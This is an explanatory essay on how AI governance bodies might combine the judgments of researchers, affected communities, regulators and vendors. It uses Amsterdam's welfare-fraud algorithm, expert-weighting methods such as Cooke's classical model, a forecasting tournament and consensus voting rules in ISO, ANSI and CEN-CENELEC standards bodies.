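# Combining the judgments of researchers, affected communities, regulators and industry in AI governance

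## The four groups and what has to be decided

AI governance is the set of laws, technical standards, codes of practice and official permissions through which public bodies and companies control how people build and use artificial intelligence. The parliaments, regulators, standards committees and city councils that make these rules seldom know enough to do it alone. They take advice from technical researchers, the people AI systems affect, the authorities that enforce the law and the companies that make the systems. These four groups know different things, want different things and often disagree, and there is no accepted test of which is most competent overall. A committee that has listened to all four still needs a way to combine their judgments into one decision.

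Social choice theory, as the philosopher Christian List describes it in *Social Choice Theory*, is a cluster of formal models and results about turning individual inputs, such as votes, preferences or judgments, into collective ones. An aggregation rule is a fixed procedure that takes the judgments of several people or groups and returns a single collective judgment. Majority voting is a familiar example.

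### What each group knows and wants

*The Last Vote* (Subramanyam Sahoo and Chhawacharia, 2025) proposes a scheme for governing language models that reserves a place for seven kinds of expertise, arguing that none can replace another. The paper did not test this list, and a real case better shows what the differences between kinds of expertise mean in practice. Between 2019 and 2023, the city of Amsterdam developed Smart Check, a machine-learning model that scored welfare applications and flagged those investigators should examine. Reporters reconstructed its history in Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025).

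Technical researchers know how a system behaves in tests. Amsterdam's analysts ran their first model on real applications and found it nearly twice as likely to wrongly flag an applicant with a non-Western nationality as one with a Western nationality. They also checked the human caseworkers and found they were more likely to wrongly flag Dutch nationals and women. Few people outside the project could have produced either result. But researchers also have a stake in seeing their methods used, and they disagree with one another. Hans de Zwart, a researcher and digital rights advocate who advised the city, concluded from the same bias tests that correcting the model for one group would leave others, such as migrant women, unprotected.

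An affected community consists of the people who bear the effects of an AI system, whether or not they use it or were consulted about it. Its members know what happens to people after a system flags them. In Amsterdam, investigators could demand bank records from flagged benefit applicants, summon them to city hall and visit some homes unannounced, while payments were on hold. The city put its plan to the Participation Council, a body of up to 15 benefit recipients, advocates and interest-group representatives. In March 2022 the council told the city to stop, arguing that the intrusion was disproportionate when only around 3% of applications were fraudulent. Its members had an obvious interest in a secure income and fewer inspections, and some would rather the city had spent its effort on benefits that lag behind the cost of living. It is often unclear who may speak for such a community,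 and Sahoo and Chhawacharia list this among the gaps in their own scheme.

Regulators and other public authorities know the law and the chain of responsibility. *Co-constructing sociotechnical AI governance* (de Troya, Enbergs and colleagues, 2026) examines Avola, a rule-based program that helps caseworkers in a Dutch city decide who is eligible for welfare. Six people reviewed a draft map of the system and were asked what was missing. Municipal staff added the aldermen, who approve or reject such systems before use, and the bodies above them up to the national parliament. Staff of civil society organisations added routes for complaint, including the data protection authority and the civil courts, and asked who had carried out the risk assessments. Ombudsman staff, who mediate between citizens and the city, added least. One of them called the meeting of citizen and caseworker "the only human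 connection" on the map. Six maps from one city cannot show how common such gaps are, but here the groups clearly noticed different parts of the system.

Authorities' aims are harder to identify because they answer for budgets as well as rights. Amsterdam expected Smart Check to save €2.4 million a year and keep up to 125 residents out of debt collection. Rutger Groot Wassink, the alderman who ended the pilot, later said he would have found it very difficult to justify a biased algorithm to the other parties. The city also both used the system and had authority over it.

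Industry knows what the systems cost to build, what competitors are doing and how the product works internally. De Troya and colleagues could not tell from the city's paperwork how carefully anyone had evaluated Avola, and they acknowledged that the contractor, Bizzomate, might have a rigorous procedure that the paperwork left out. Companies want sales and low compliance costs, and consultants want to keep their clients. Deloitte, for example, held a €35,000 contract on Smart Check and was among the organisations that approved it. The contract proves nothing about Deloitte's judgment, but a committee has to allow for such ties.

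The boundaries between the groups are rough. *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development* (2025) counts engineers, lawyers and managers as stakeholders inside a company developing AI, and users, affected individuals, at-risk groups and external auditors as stakeholders outside it. An engineer at a vendor therefore has a researcher's knowledge and a vendor's interest. The groups are also not equally represented. Radu (2021), cited in *Education-centered critical policy analysis of AI* (2026), found that government, academia, industry and technical actors were more visible in national AI policy processes than civil society, end-users and marginalised communities.

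### What they decide

European standards committees, which work by consensus among the interests present, regularly have to set numerical thresholds. Smart Check, for example, sent every welfare application with a risk score above 0.56 to investigators. Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* concluded from the pilot that this threshold was too low. Raising it spares more honest people from investigation but lets more faulty claims through. Researchers can estimate how many of each, but the estimates don't settle which mistake is worse.

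When a law or code is drafted, the groups have to decide on its wording, and a group may care about only one definition. *Democratizing AI Governance* (Ter-Minassian, 2025) follows Brazil's AI bill through a drafting commission that worked for over 240 days, a Senate committee that took in 85 amendments, and a series of public hearings. Outsiders cannot easily tell which contributions changed the text. The EU's AI Act also provides for standing advisory bodies, with separate ones for scientists and stakeholders.

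Permission to deploy is a yes-or-no decision about one system in one place. It usually falls to a named official, as with the aldermen in the Avola case. In Amsterdam, Groot Wassink stopped Smart Check in November 2023, and the city council later endorsed the decision.

### An invented example

The following case is invented. A committee of researchers, welfare claimants, regulators and vendors must decide whether to adopt a test for AI systems that flag welfare claims for fraud checks. The members have three claims in front of them:

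- **T**: systems that pass the test wrongly flag fewer than 2% of honest claimants.
- **R**: if T holds, honest claimants suffer no serious harm.
- **S**: honest claimants suffer no serious harm.

T and R are the premises, the separate claims on which the decision rests, and S is the conclusion. Anyone who accepts both T and R has to accept S.

T can be true even if about two in five investigations are mistaken. Suppose 10,000 people claim and 3% of them are dishonest, the share the Participation Council cited in Amsterdam. A system that satisfies T may wrongly flag up to 193 of the 9,700 honest claimants. If it also catches all 300 dishonest ones, 39% of its 493 flags fall on honest people. T would still be a demanding test. According to figures Lighthouse Reports published, Amsterdam's first model wrongly flagged 25.86% of innocent Dutch applicants and 43.88% of innocent non-Dutch ones.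 Innocence is defined more strictly in those figures, because the city's label was "investigation worthy", which could cover a paperwork error as well as fraud. An honest applicant who had made such an error would not count as wrongly flagged.

R concerns what happens to the 193. The Dutch government used an algorithm to look for fraud in childcare benefits and wrongly accused nearly 35,000 parents over six years. Many fell into debt, and the cabinet resigned over the affair in 2021. Amnesty International's *Dutch childcare benefit scandal an urgent wake-up call to ban racist algorithms* (2021) also reports divorces and mental illness, and notes that the civil servants who reviewed flagged cases were not told why the system had scored someone as high-risk. When a wrong flag has these consequences, a 2% error rate does not protect the people wrongly flagged, though it might if a wrong flag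 led only to a polite phone call. A researcher can establish T to three decimal places without learning anything about R, and the claimants have better evidence about R.

### Beliefs and preferences

T is a factual claim, true or false regardless of what the committee wants. R and S are also largely factual, although the word "serious" involves a value judgment. Wanting to catch more fraud, or to spare claimants more visits, is a preference. The decision to adopt the test involves both factual claims and preferences, and a procedure that works for one can fail for the other.

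Wlodek Rabinowicz (2011), in *Democracy*, distinguishes preferences from judgments by contrasting a referendum, which on one reading combines voters' preferences, with a committee that combines its members' judgments. The committee's question may be entirely factual, such as whether a planned bridge will withstand heavy traffic. He also points out that someone can judge one option better and still prefer another. A vendor may believe that a strict test is better for the public but prefer a lax one.

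Suppose the committee has ten members and two drafts of the test, A and B. Three members rank A above B and seven rank them level. If these rankings are preferences, the committee should choose A, because that pleases three people and disappoints no one. If they are judgments about which draft is better, the committee should judge the drafts equally good, because seven members claim this and only three claim that A is better.

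Rabinowicz has a simple proof of this. Let *k* be the distance between the rankings "A above B" and "level", on any measure of distance. The average distance to the ten members' rankings is 7*k*/10 from "A above B" and 3*k*/10 from "level". A rule that picks the ranking closest on average to the members' rankings will therefore pick "level". He concludes that such a rule suits judgments but is wrong for preferences. His proof covers two options, and the result doesn't always hold with three or more.

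Judgments are also logically connected in a way that separate policy preferences need not be. In a 2002 paper on combining sets of judgments, List and Pettit identify this as the crucial difference. A group that ranks options can treat each issue separately, but a group that judges connected claims must reach a coherent set, so the committee can't accept T and R and deny S.

One argument for leaving AI governance to experts, which Ter-Minassian reports from Klein's *Le goût du vrai*, is that evidence, not popular agreement, settles scientific truth, so giving every voice equal weight misleads. The argument is strong for T but much weaker for how to trade fraud against intrusion. Ter-Minassian replies that many governance decisions depend on social effects that non-specialists can understand. In practice, as Rabinowicz notes, some committee members will vote their personal preferences and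 call them judgments, and a vendor who declares T true may be doing that.

### Why competence is hard to compare

Competence here means how likely a person or group is to judge a given question correctly, and it can differ from question to question. To say that one group is more competent than another, a committee needs a common scale on which to compare them. Weather forecasters can be compared this way because they all answer the same question, whether it will rain tomorrow, and the answer is known by the next evening.

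The first condition fails easily even among academics. In *Opinion Aggregation and Individual Expertise*, Martini and Sprenger (2015) imagine an economist and a political scientist who each forecast China's growth over the next fifty years. One has a good record on economic indicators and the other on geopolitical events. Which record matters more depends on which forces will shape China's growth, and nobody knows that yet. The best-known remedy is Roger Cooke's 1991 method, in which an organiser asks the experts "seed questions" from their own field, whose answers they don't already know, and weights each expert by how well they do. Martini and Sprenger accept the method only where someone can define the problem in great detail and find relevant seed questions.

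The welfare committee would struggle to meet those terms, because the mix of seed questions would determine which group scored highest. Researchers would do best on questions about error rates, and claimants would do best on questions about how long it takes to restore a stopped payment.

The second condition fails because nobody collects the answers. In the Avola case, the city gave no error rate in its fundamental rights assessment. It wrote that errors happened but were "so marginal that no number can be attached to it". A caseworker, a claimant and a vendor could have disagreed for years about how often the program went wrong, with no figure to settle the question.

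Measurement is of limited help. Amsterdam ran a pilot, but two accounts of its results conflict. According to the city's summary on openresearch.amsterdam, the model appeared to outperform the old method, with fewer false positives, while the analysis of bias was inconclusive. Lighthouse Reports, using aggregate data from the city, found more investigations, hardly any change in the likelihood of finding a faulty application, and a new tendency to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals. The city had also admitted that its labels for past cases were open to subjective interpretation. T is the easiest of the three claims to check, but the groups might still disagree about who had been right, and for R there is rarely any count.

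### Two ways to fail and five ways to proceed

Capture occurs when a public decision process steadily shifts towards the interests of a group it exists to govern. It can happen without bribery. Martini and Sprenger warn, for example, that an interest group that gets to choose the scale for measuring expertise can choose one that favours the outcome it wants.

Tokenism is inviting people to take part without giving their input a real chance of changing the decision. Arnstein (1969) contrasted it with forms of participation that let affected groups influence the outcome.

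There are five main views on how a committee like the invented one should combine what it hears. Weighting means giving each group influence according to its record of being right. Balancing means treating the groups as interests and adopting only what no important interest firmly opposes. Dividing means letting each group settle the claims it knows best, such as T for researchers and R for claimants, and drawing the conclusion from their answers. Citizen judgment means having ordinary people chosen by lot hear all four groups, deliberate and reach a verdict. Keeping apart means leaving the judgments unmerged and sending the responsible official a report of who disagrees with whom, and about what.

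## Weighting each group by its record of being right

People who hold the weighting view argue that a committee facing a factual question wants the correct answer, so it should listen more to members who have been correct more often. An equal vote for everyone ignores their records. Reputation is a poor guide to expertise. Martini and Sprenger cite studies that found a substantial gap between people's actual expertise and the expertise their colleagues credit them with. The committee should therefore ask everyone questions whose answers it can later check, and give each person or group influence according to the results, so that a welfare claimant who does better than the professors has more influence than they do.

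### The jury theorem and the best weights

The case for pooling votes goes back to the Marquis de Condorcet, an eighteenth-century French mathematician. His jury theorem, as List states it in *Collective Wisdom*, assumes that jurors err independently and that each has the same chance of judging correctly whether a defendant is guilty, better than a coin toss but short of certainty. The majority is then more likely to be right than any single juror, and its chance of being right approaches certainty as the jury grows. If each juror is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 64.8% of the time in a jury of three, about 75% in a jury of eleven and about 98% in a jury of 101.

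These conditions can easily fail. If jurors are right only 40% of the time, a majority of three is right 35.2% of the time, and adding jurors lowers that figure further. If five vendors all take their figures from one consultant, the committee hears one judgment five times. The theorem also applies only to questions with a correct answer, so it does not help decide whose preferences should prevail. The best-known result on that problem, Arrow's theorem, is far less encouraging.

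Equal competence is the condition that the weighting view drops. Nitzan and Paroush (1982), whose result Martini and Sprenger report, worked out how a group should vote when its members differ in competence. Suppose the two possible answers are equally likely at the outset and members err independently. The group is then right most often if each member's vote carries the weight

*w* = ln(*p* / (1 − *p*)),

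where *p* is the probability that the member is right, and the side with the greater total weight wins. A member who is right half the time gets a weight of zero. Anyone who does worse than that gets a negative weight, which means the committee should count the vote for the opposite side.

Suppose that in a committee of three, Anna is right 90% of the time, Bram 70% and Chris 60%. Their weights are 2.20, 0.85 and 0.41. Bram and Chris together have 1.25, less than Anna alone, so the best rule is to follow Anna, which is right 90% of the time. A simple majority is right 83.4% of the time, the sum of the cases where all three are right (37.8%), only Chris is wrong (25.2%), only Bram is wrong (16.2%) and only Anna is wrong (4.2%).

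The whole difference comes from the 15% of cases in which Anna disagrees with both of the others. That 15% consists of 10.8% in which she is right and 4.2% in which they are right, so following her raises accuracy by 6.6 percentage points.

The formula can let two weaker members outvote the best one. If Anna is right 80% of the time and Bram and Chris 70% each, her weight is 1.39 and their combined weight is 1.69. Any two members can therefore outvote the third, as under simple majority, and the committee is right 82.6% of the time, compared with 80% for Anna alone.

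The logarithm comes from Bayes' theorem. Anna's "yes" multiplies the odds in favour of "yes" by nine, because she is nine times as likely to say "yes" when the answer is yes as when it is no. Bram's "no" divides the odds by 7/3. Taking logarithms turns the multiplication and division into addition and subtraction, so each answer becomes a weighted vote. The derivation also shows why independence matters. If Bram and Chris always agree because they read the same report, multiplying by both of their odds counts the same evidence twice.

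A committee will not know its members' competence precisely, but rough weights can still help. Martini and Sprenger describe a result by Klein and Sprenger (2015) for groups that average numerical estimates instead of voting. If the members' estimates are independent and unbiased, any set of weights between equal weights and the best weights beats the plain average.

If two analysts estimate a system's error rate with average squared errors of 1 and 2, weighting their estimates equally gives a combined estimate with an average squared error of 0.75. The best weights, two-thirds and one-third, reduce this only to 0.67, while ignoring the less accurate analyst raises it to 1. In this example, exaggerating the weights does more harm than choosing the best ones does good, which helps to explain why the forecasting scholar J. Scott Armstrong advises equal weights unless there is strong evidence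 against them. Martini and Sprenger likewise put the burden of proof on those who want unequal weights.

### Roger Cooke's classical model

Cooke's method of seed questions, usually called the classical model, is an attempt to meet that burden. *An In-Depth Perspective on the Classical Model* (Hanea and Nane, 2021) describes the procedure in detail.

An analyst first writes the seed questions, and must already have the answers or expect them soon. For a study of vaccination, the analyst might ask in November for a figure that the World Health Organization will publish in December. Cooke originally recommended eight to ten seed questions, but Hanea and Nane advise at least fifteen for most studies.

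Each expert then answers every question with three numbers. The expert thinks the true value has a 5% chance of being below the lowest number, a 50% chance of being below the middle one, and a 5% chance of being above the highest. For example, an expert might estimate that a system wrongly flags between 1% and 6% of honest claimants, with a middle estimate of 2.5%. The experts also give three such numbers for each question the committee wants answered.

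The calibration score measures whether the stated uncertainty is honest. If it is, about 5% of true answers should fall below an expert's lowest number, 45% between the lowest and the middle, 45% between the middle and the highest, and 5% above. The analyst counts where the answers actually fell. If *M* is the number of seed questions, *s* the observed shares and *p* the expected shares, the analyst computes

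2*M* × Σ *s* ln(*s* / *p*),

summed over the four intervals. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly honest expert would, by bad luck, get a figure at least this large. With ten questions, an expert with one answer below the range, one above it and four in each middle interval scores 0.83, the highest possible. An expert with three answers below the range and three above it scores about 0.002. Hanea and Nane warn against reading much into small differences, and give the example of two experts who scored 0.83 and 0.39 although their answers differed only in four middle values.

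Calibration alone would reward experts for giving very wide ranges, which can capture nearly every answer. The information score corrects for this by measuring how far an expert's answer departs from a flat spread over all plausible values. On a scale from 0 to 100, an expert who answers 40, 50 and 60 scores about 1.1, and one who answers 30, 50 and 70 scores 0.55.

Each expert's weight is proportional to their calibration score multiplied by their information score, and it drops to zero if calibration falls below a cutoff. Suppose three experts have calibration scores of 0.40, 0.10 and 0.002 and information scores of 1, 2 and 3. With a cutoff of 0.05, the products are 0.40, 0.20 and zero, so the weights are two-thirds, one-third and zero. The third expert is the most precise but gets no weight because they are poorly calibrated. The analyst uses the weights to average the experts' probability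 distributions, and can then score that average on the seed questions as if it were another expert.

Hanea and Nane call the outcome "rational consensus". The experts agree beforehand on how to combine their answers, even if they disagree about the answer itself, and nobody can bargain over the result afterwards. This is the best argument for using the method among groups with conflicting interests, because a vendor who skews an estimate risks being given less weight, provided the vendor can't tell the seed questions from the real ones.

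### What the validation studies found

Analysts have used the model for nuclear safety, volcanic eruptions and the melting of ice sheets, producing a large amount of data on experts whose answers could be checked. *Expert forecasting with and without uncertainty quantification and weighting* (Cooke, Marti and Mazzuchi, 2020) analysed 49 studies with 530 experts and 580 seed questions. About three-quarters of the experts failed the usual 5% statistical test of whether their ranges were accurate. Equal weighting therefore gives most of the influence to people who misjudge how much they know.

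The analysts derived weights from 80% of the seed questions in each study, tested them on the remaining 20%, and repeated this for the possible ways of splitting the questions. Performance weights beat equal weights in 42 of the 49 studies. If the two were equally good, performance weights would win at least 42 studies about twice in ten million tries.

Cooke and colleagues also tested whether experts differ in lasting ways, since an expert might score badly only because they were tired that day. They randomly shuffled the answers among the members of each panel, a thousand times per study. If the differences between experts were just noise, the real panel's average calibration should have ranked in the top 5% of the shuffled versions in two or three of the 49 studies, but it did so in 20.

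Cooke invented the method and co-wrote its main validation studies, whose results are not entirely in its favor. On the held-out questions, the weighted combinations were slightly less well calibrated than the equal ones, with an average score of 0.43 against 0.54, but they performed better overall because their ranges were narrower. A regulator who mainly fears an unpleasant surprise may prefer the wider ranges.

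For single best estimates, too, most of the gain came from asking experts how unsure they were rather than from weighting them. A plain average of experts' middle values missed the truth by 1.65 times as much as the weighted combination did, and by 1.46 times as much as an equal-weight combination of their full distributions. The equal-weight combination therefore missed by only about 13% more than the weighted one.

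Individual weights can also change sharply with the choice of seed questions. In a 2018 study of ice sheets with 20 experts and 16 seed questions, eight experts received some weight for at least one choice of 13 of the 16 questions. For seven of those eight, the weight ranged from zero to one across the choices. Cooke and colleagues conclude that their tests validate the method but no particular set of weights. That distinction is statistically sound, but it would be hard to explain to a patients' group or a trade association whose weight had just dropped to zero.

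Earlier tests gave mixed results. Colson and Cooke (2017), in *Cross validation for the classical model of structured expert judgment*, report that Clemen found performance weights did better in 9 of 14 studies, too few to rule out chance. Lin and Cheng found a significant advantage for performance weights in one analysis and none in a larger one. These researchers removed one seed question at a time and predicted it from the rest, a method that Colson and Cooke argue biases the test against performance weights.

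Their example is a coin that has landed heads and tails equally often. One expert puts the chance of heads at 80% and another at 20%, so they get equal weight. Removing one tail makes the first expert look four times as credible as the second, so the combination gives tails only a 32% chance, even though the removed toss it has to predict was a tail. The objection is convincing. Colson and Cooke's own test, which holds out a fifth of the questions, favoured weighting in 26 of 33 studies.

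All these tests use some seed questions to set the weights and others to check them. Almost none of the questions that prompted the studies have known answers, which is why the sponsors asked experts. The evidence for weighting therefore applies to a real decision only as far as the seed questions resemble the ones it depends on.

### Groups that answer different questions

In an ordinary application, the experts on a panel share a field and answer the same seed questions, but the four groups in AI governance don't share a field. Suppose the researchers on the welfare committee answer fifteen questions about error rates and the claimants answer fifteen about what happens after a flag. To get the researchers' weight, the analyst divides their score by the sum of everyone's scores, which adds together results from two different tests.

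The groups' calibration scores are comparable in a limited sense, because a given probability from fifteen questions means the same thing in any field. They measure how well each group knows the limits of its knowledge of its own subject. Information scores depend on the range of answers that a particular panel gave, and Colson and Cooke note that they can be compared within a study but not between studies. Because the weights combine both scores, they are undefined without shared seed questions.

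The Nitzan–Paroush formula has the same problem. To use it to judge whether honest claimants come to serious harm when a system passes the test, the committee needs the probability that researchers are right about harm. Researchers may have been right 90% of the time about error rates, but they have no record on harm. Their weight should be zero if they are right about harm half the time and 2.20 if they are right 90% of the time, and the committee has no measurements that favour either number.

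Shared seed questions would give each group a weight, but an average score can hide which kinds of question the group answers well. Suppose researchers are right 90% of the time about error rates and 60% about harm, and claimants the reverse. On a test with equal numbers of both kinds of question, each group averages 75% and gets a weight of 1.10. Whenever the two disagree, their votes cancel and the committee can only toss a coin, so it is right 75% of the time overall. With separate weights for each kind of question, it would follow the researchers on error rates and the claimants on harm, and be right 90% of the time.

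Testing the groups on more questions about one subject than another also distorts their weights. With ten questions on error rates and five on harm, the researchers average 80% and the claimants 70%, so the researchers prevail on everything, including harm, where they are less accurate.

Defenders of the model reply that an analyst should set seed questions separately for each field. Hanea and Nane likewise recommend that when a study spans several disciplines, the organisers should balance the questions or, if resources allow, set up separate panels. They say researchers don't yet know how well experts extrapolate to neighbouring fields. They cite a little discouraging evidence on a related point. In a couple of studies, experts who did well at estimating single quantities tended to do worse at judging how those quantities depend on one another.

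The World Health Organization used separate panels to estimate how much disease comes from food. Aspinall, Cooke and colleagues (2016) report in *Evaluation of a Performance-Based Expert Elicitation* that 72 experts served on 134 panels of about thirteen people, so the average expert sat on about two dozen. According to *World Health Organization Estimates of the Relative Contributions of Food*, the organisers set up a separate panel for each of fourteen subregions to judge the germs that cause diarrhoea, and worldwide panels for hazards such as lead and hepatitis A. Experts were largely free to choose which hazards and regions to judge.

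Field-by-field weighting suited this task because no panel's estimates had to be chosen over another's. The lead and hepatitis A panels gave separate estimates, and the organisation needed both. The questions were also all numerical and of one type.

Some questions in AI governance are like this. A city could ask several researchers to predict the false-flag rate in the next quarter's pilot and weight each researcher by how accurate the prediction was. It could ask claimants and their advisers how many weeks a stopped payment takes to resume, or what share of wrongly flagged households fall behind on rent, and check the answers against its own files. The city would then know which members of each group are more reliable and have a better estimate of each fact.

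The method gives the committee no way to weigh the researchers' estimate of one fact against the claimants' estimate of another. If the committee takes each group's answer on its own subject, it is dividing the questions among the groups rather than weighting their judgments. Seed questions also cannot determine how much harm is "serious", because no later observation will reveal the answer.

### AI specialists against skilled forecasters

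The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies prediction methods, ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022. It put the same questions to 89 experts in fields such as AI, biology and nuclear weapons, and to 80 superforecasters, whose claim to competence was instead a record of accurate predictions over short periods, usually on subjects outside any specialism (*Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*).

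The participants answered 172 questions, some due to resolve within a couple of years and others about the year 2100. They went through four stages of forecasting and discussion. The institute paid them for accuracy and for written arguments that improved other people's forecasts, so each side had a reason to share what it knew.

Four months of argument changed few minds, and the two groups stayed far apart. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"* (2023) reports that the median expert put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 6%, and the median superforecaster put it at 1%. For a catastrophe, meaning an event that kills at least a tenth of humanity within five years, the figures were 20% and 9%, including the chance of extinction. The gap was widest on AI and narrowest on nuclear war.

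Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* that participants looked for evidence that confirmed their views, and did so more freely when no event could soon prove them wrong. They cite as support that the people most worried about AI made extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near term.

A gap between these experts and superforecasters may partly reflect who signed up and who stayed. About 42% of the experts had attended a meetup for effective altruism, a movement in which worry about catastrophic AI is common, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Readers of the institute's announcement also pointed out that 51% of the experts dropped out, compared with 19% of the superforecasters.

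By mid-2025, 38 of the tournament's questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters and experts answering within their own field were almost equally accurate. The most and least accurate groups in the tournament differed by 0.18 standard deviations, which was not statistically significant. Superforecasters and experts were both far more accurate than a sample of the educated public, but individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat a simple program that extended the current trend, or one that predicted no change. The median of all the forecasts was more accurate than the typical individual's forecasts by about one standard deviation, a much larger gain than choosing between the groups could have offered.

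The overall tie conceals differences of the kind that an average score hides:

| Question | Superforecasters | Domain experts | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability given to AI reaching gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% | It did |
| Average probability given to the observed results on four AI measures, including the Olympiad | 9.7% | 24.6% | All four occurred |
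| Cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity in 2024, per kilogram | $4.50 | $3.50 | $7.50 |
| Carbon dioxide captured directly from the air in 2024, in millions of tonnes | 0.32 | 0.60 | 0.01 |

Both groups underestimated progress in AI, and the superforecasters did so by more. Both also overestimated progress in climate technology, where the experts' errors were larger. A committee that weighted the groups by their overall scores would have given them equal weight on both subjects. Four AI results and two climate results are too few to set separate weights for each subject, but they suggest that using a single weight for each group would have been wrong.

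The scores did not help settle the long-term questions that had divided the groups. The institute found correlations close to zero between participants' short-run accuracy and their views of the risks by 2100. Another measure from the tournament did favour one side, because participants who were best at predicting other participants' forecasts gave lower estimates of catastrophe from every source. But using this skill as a weight would mean assuming that people who are better at predicting their colleagues' forecasts are also more likely to be right about 2100.

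The next batch of questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters put the chance at 1% and the domain experts at 9%.

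## Balancing the interests and requiring consensus

Weighting the four groups' judgments requires a record of their past answers on a common scale, which they rarely have. Supporters of balancing argue that a committee can do without this record, because it never has to decide which group is more competent if it gives every important interest a seat and overrides none. Standards bodies have worked roughly this way for decades.

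### What counts as consensus

The International Organization for Standardization and the International Electrotechnical Commission run technical committees whose members are national standards bodies. Their joint directives define consensus as general agreement without "sustained opposition to substantial issues" from any important part of the interests concerned. The committee must also have tried to take account of everyone's views and reconcile conflicting arguments, but consensus "need not imply unanimity".

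Opposition counts as sustained only if an important part of an interest maintains it at minuted meetings and it is incompatible with what the rest of the committee agrees on. The committee's leaders decide, case by case, which interests are concerned and whether the opposition qualifies. If it does not qualify, they record it and carry on. If it does, they must try in good faith to resolve it, but they need not succeed, and the directives expressly rule out a veto. A committee can therefore override sustained opposition, despite the slogan that nobody is overridden, though opponents can appeal.

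Once the leaders find consensus, the draft goes to all national bodies for a twelve-week vote. It passes if at least two-thirds of the votes from the committee's participating members are in favour and no more than a quarter of all votes are against. If the only voters are 24 participating members, a result of 17 to 7 meets the two-thirds rule but exceeds the one-quarter limit, so seven countries can stop a draft.

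Abstentions do not count, and neither do negative votes without technical comments. In the welfare-claims case, a country that thinks a 2% error rate harms too many people would have to put that objection in technical terms for its vote to count. If the committee's leaders doubted that the comments were technical and could not agree with the country, the dispute would go to a higher board.

### Who gets a seat

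A rule against overriding interests offers little protection if one interest dominates the committee. The American National Standards Institute (ANSI) accredits the organisations that write American National Standards, and ANSI (2025) forbids any single interest category, organisation or individual to dominate the process. Under its "historical" criteria for balance, no category may make up more than one-third of a committee that writes safety-related standards, or a majority of a committee that writes other standards. A standards developer can ask ANSI to approve a different formula.

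Standards developers must consider at least three categories: producers, users and general interest. They can add others, such as the directly affected public or regulatory agencies, but may not invent categories to get around the balance requirements. Members normally belong to the category of their employer or sponsor, so a consultant paid by a vendor to attend would count as a producer.

ANSI's example of a voting rule requires a majority of the committee to vote and two-thirds of those voting to approve. On a twelve-member committee, the one-third cap for safety-related standards lets vendors hold four seats. If everyone votes and only the vendors object, the draft passes by eight to four, exactly two-thirds. If one other member abstains, the vote is seven to four, or 64%, and the draft fails. On a standard unrelated to safety, vendors could hold six seats and block any draft on their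 own. Their power to block a test for welfare algorithms would therefore depend largely on whether the test counts as safety-related.

ANSI also gives objectors rights that don't depend on how many of them there are. The developer must try to resolve each objection and explain its response in writing. It must also report unresolved objections to the whole committee, whose members may then change their votes. A claimant with one seat could use this procedure to show evidence about stopped payments to everyone who had voted yes.

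For international standards, a committee of the World Trade Organization adopted six principles in 2000, which appear in the WTO's *TBT Committee decisions and recommendations since 1 January 1995* (2017):

- Transparency: interested parties can see what is under way and have time to comment in writing.
- Openness: relevant bodies from all WTO members can join without discrimination.
- Impartiality and consensus: the process favours no supplier, country or region.
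- Effectiveness and relevance: standards answer regulatory and market needs without distorting competition.
- Coherence: standards bodies avoid duplicating one another's work.
- Development: developing countries get practical help to take part.

These principles mainly protect countries and their suppliers from one another. Wherever possible, each country takes part through a single delegation, so a welfare claimant has to get a hearing in their own country before the international process begins.

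### How a European standard is made

European standards combine the balancing of interests with public authority. Since 1985, many EU product laws have set only essential requirements and left the technical detail to harmonised standards, which standards bodies write at the European Commission's request. For AI, these bodies are CEN and CENELEC, private organisations whose members are national standards bodies. They set up a joint committee on AI in 2021.

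The process begins with a request from the European Commission, which says it issued one for AI in 2023 and an amended one in 2025, covering the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems. National bodies vote on whether to accept a request. Experts then draft the standards in working groups, and each group's convenor judges, with the group's agreement, whether it has reached consensus. Commission officials attend as observers without votes. Campaigners and the Commission disagree about whether large companies have too much weight among the experts.

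The finished draft goes to a public enquiry, in which anyone interested can comment through a national body. The national bodies vote at this stage, the committee revises the text, and the national bodies then vote again in a Formal Vote. Under the rules of CEN-CENELEC (2026), a standard passes in CEN if at least 55% of the votes are in favour and the countries behind them have at least 65% of the population of all the countries voting. CENELEC requires a simple majority of votes and 71% of the weighted votes. If seven of ten voting countries approve a draft in CEN but have only 60% of the population, the draft fails, so three large countries can block a standard.

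Votes on standards that the Commission requests are counted simultaneously among all members and among those from the European Economic Area (EEA), which consists of the EU, Iceland, Liechtenstein and Norway. Since July 2023, EU law has reserved decisions on these standards for the EEA members (CEN-CENELEC, *The new EU Reg. 2022/2480*, 2023). A standard passes if the EEA members approve it, even if the full membership does not. If the full membership approves it and the EEA members do not, CEN's *Voting policy* sends the matter to the technical committee and then to CEN's Technical Board. If the board cannot agree, its EEA members decide by weighted vote.

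An approved standard gains legal effect under the AI Act only when the Commission cites it in the EU's Official Journal. The Commission first checks whether the standard covers the law's requirements and whether its tests are clear and reproducible. Companies that follow a cited standard receive a "presumption of conformity": authorities presume that their products meet the legal requirements the standard covers. Member states and the European Parliament can still object, and the Commission can then restrict or withdraw the citation.

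The Commission's check limits what a committee can agree. Although ISO/IEC 42001, an existing standard for AI management systems, had international consensus, the Commission rejected it as a basis for the AI Act's rules on quality management because the standard's concept of risk differed from the Act's.

| Group | Where it can act |
|---|---|
| Researchers | As experts in working groups, on national committees and in the public enquiry |
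| Affected communities | Through consumer organisations, trade unions and other civil society groups that follow the drafting, on national committees and in the public enquiry |
| Regulators | The Commission requests, observes, assesses and cites; national authorities can join national committees; member states can object after citation |
| Industry | As experts in working groups, on national committees and in the public enquiry |

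None of the four groups has a formal vote. Under the guidance in CEN's *Enquiry/Formal Vote*, each national body should gather the views of interested parties in its country and cast a vote that reflects the balance of those views. If the parties cannot reach consensus, the national body should abstain.

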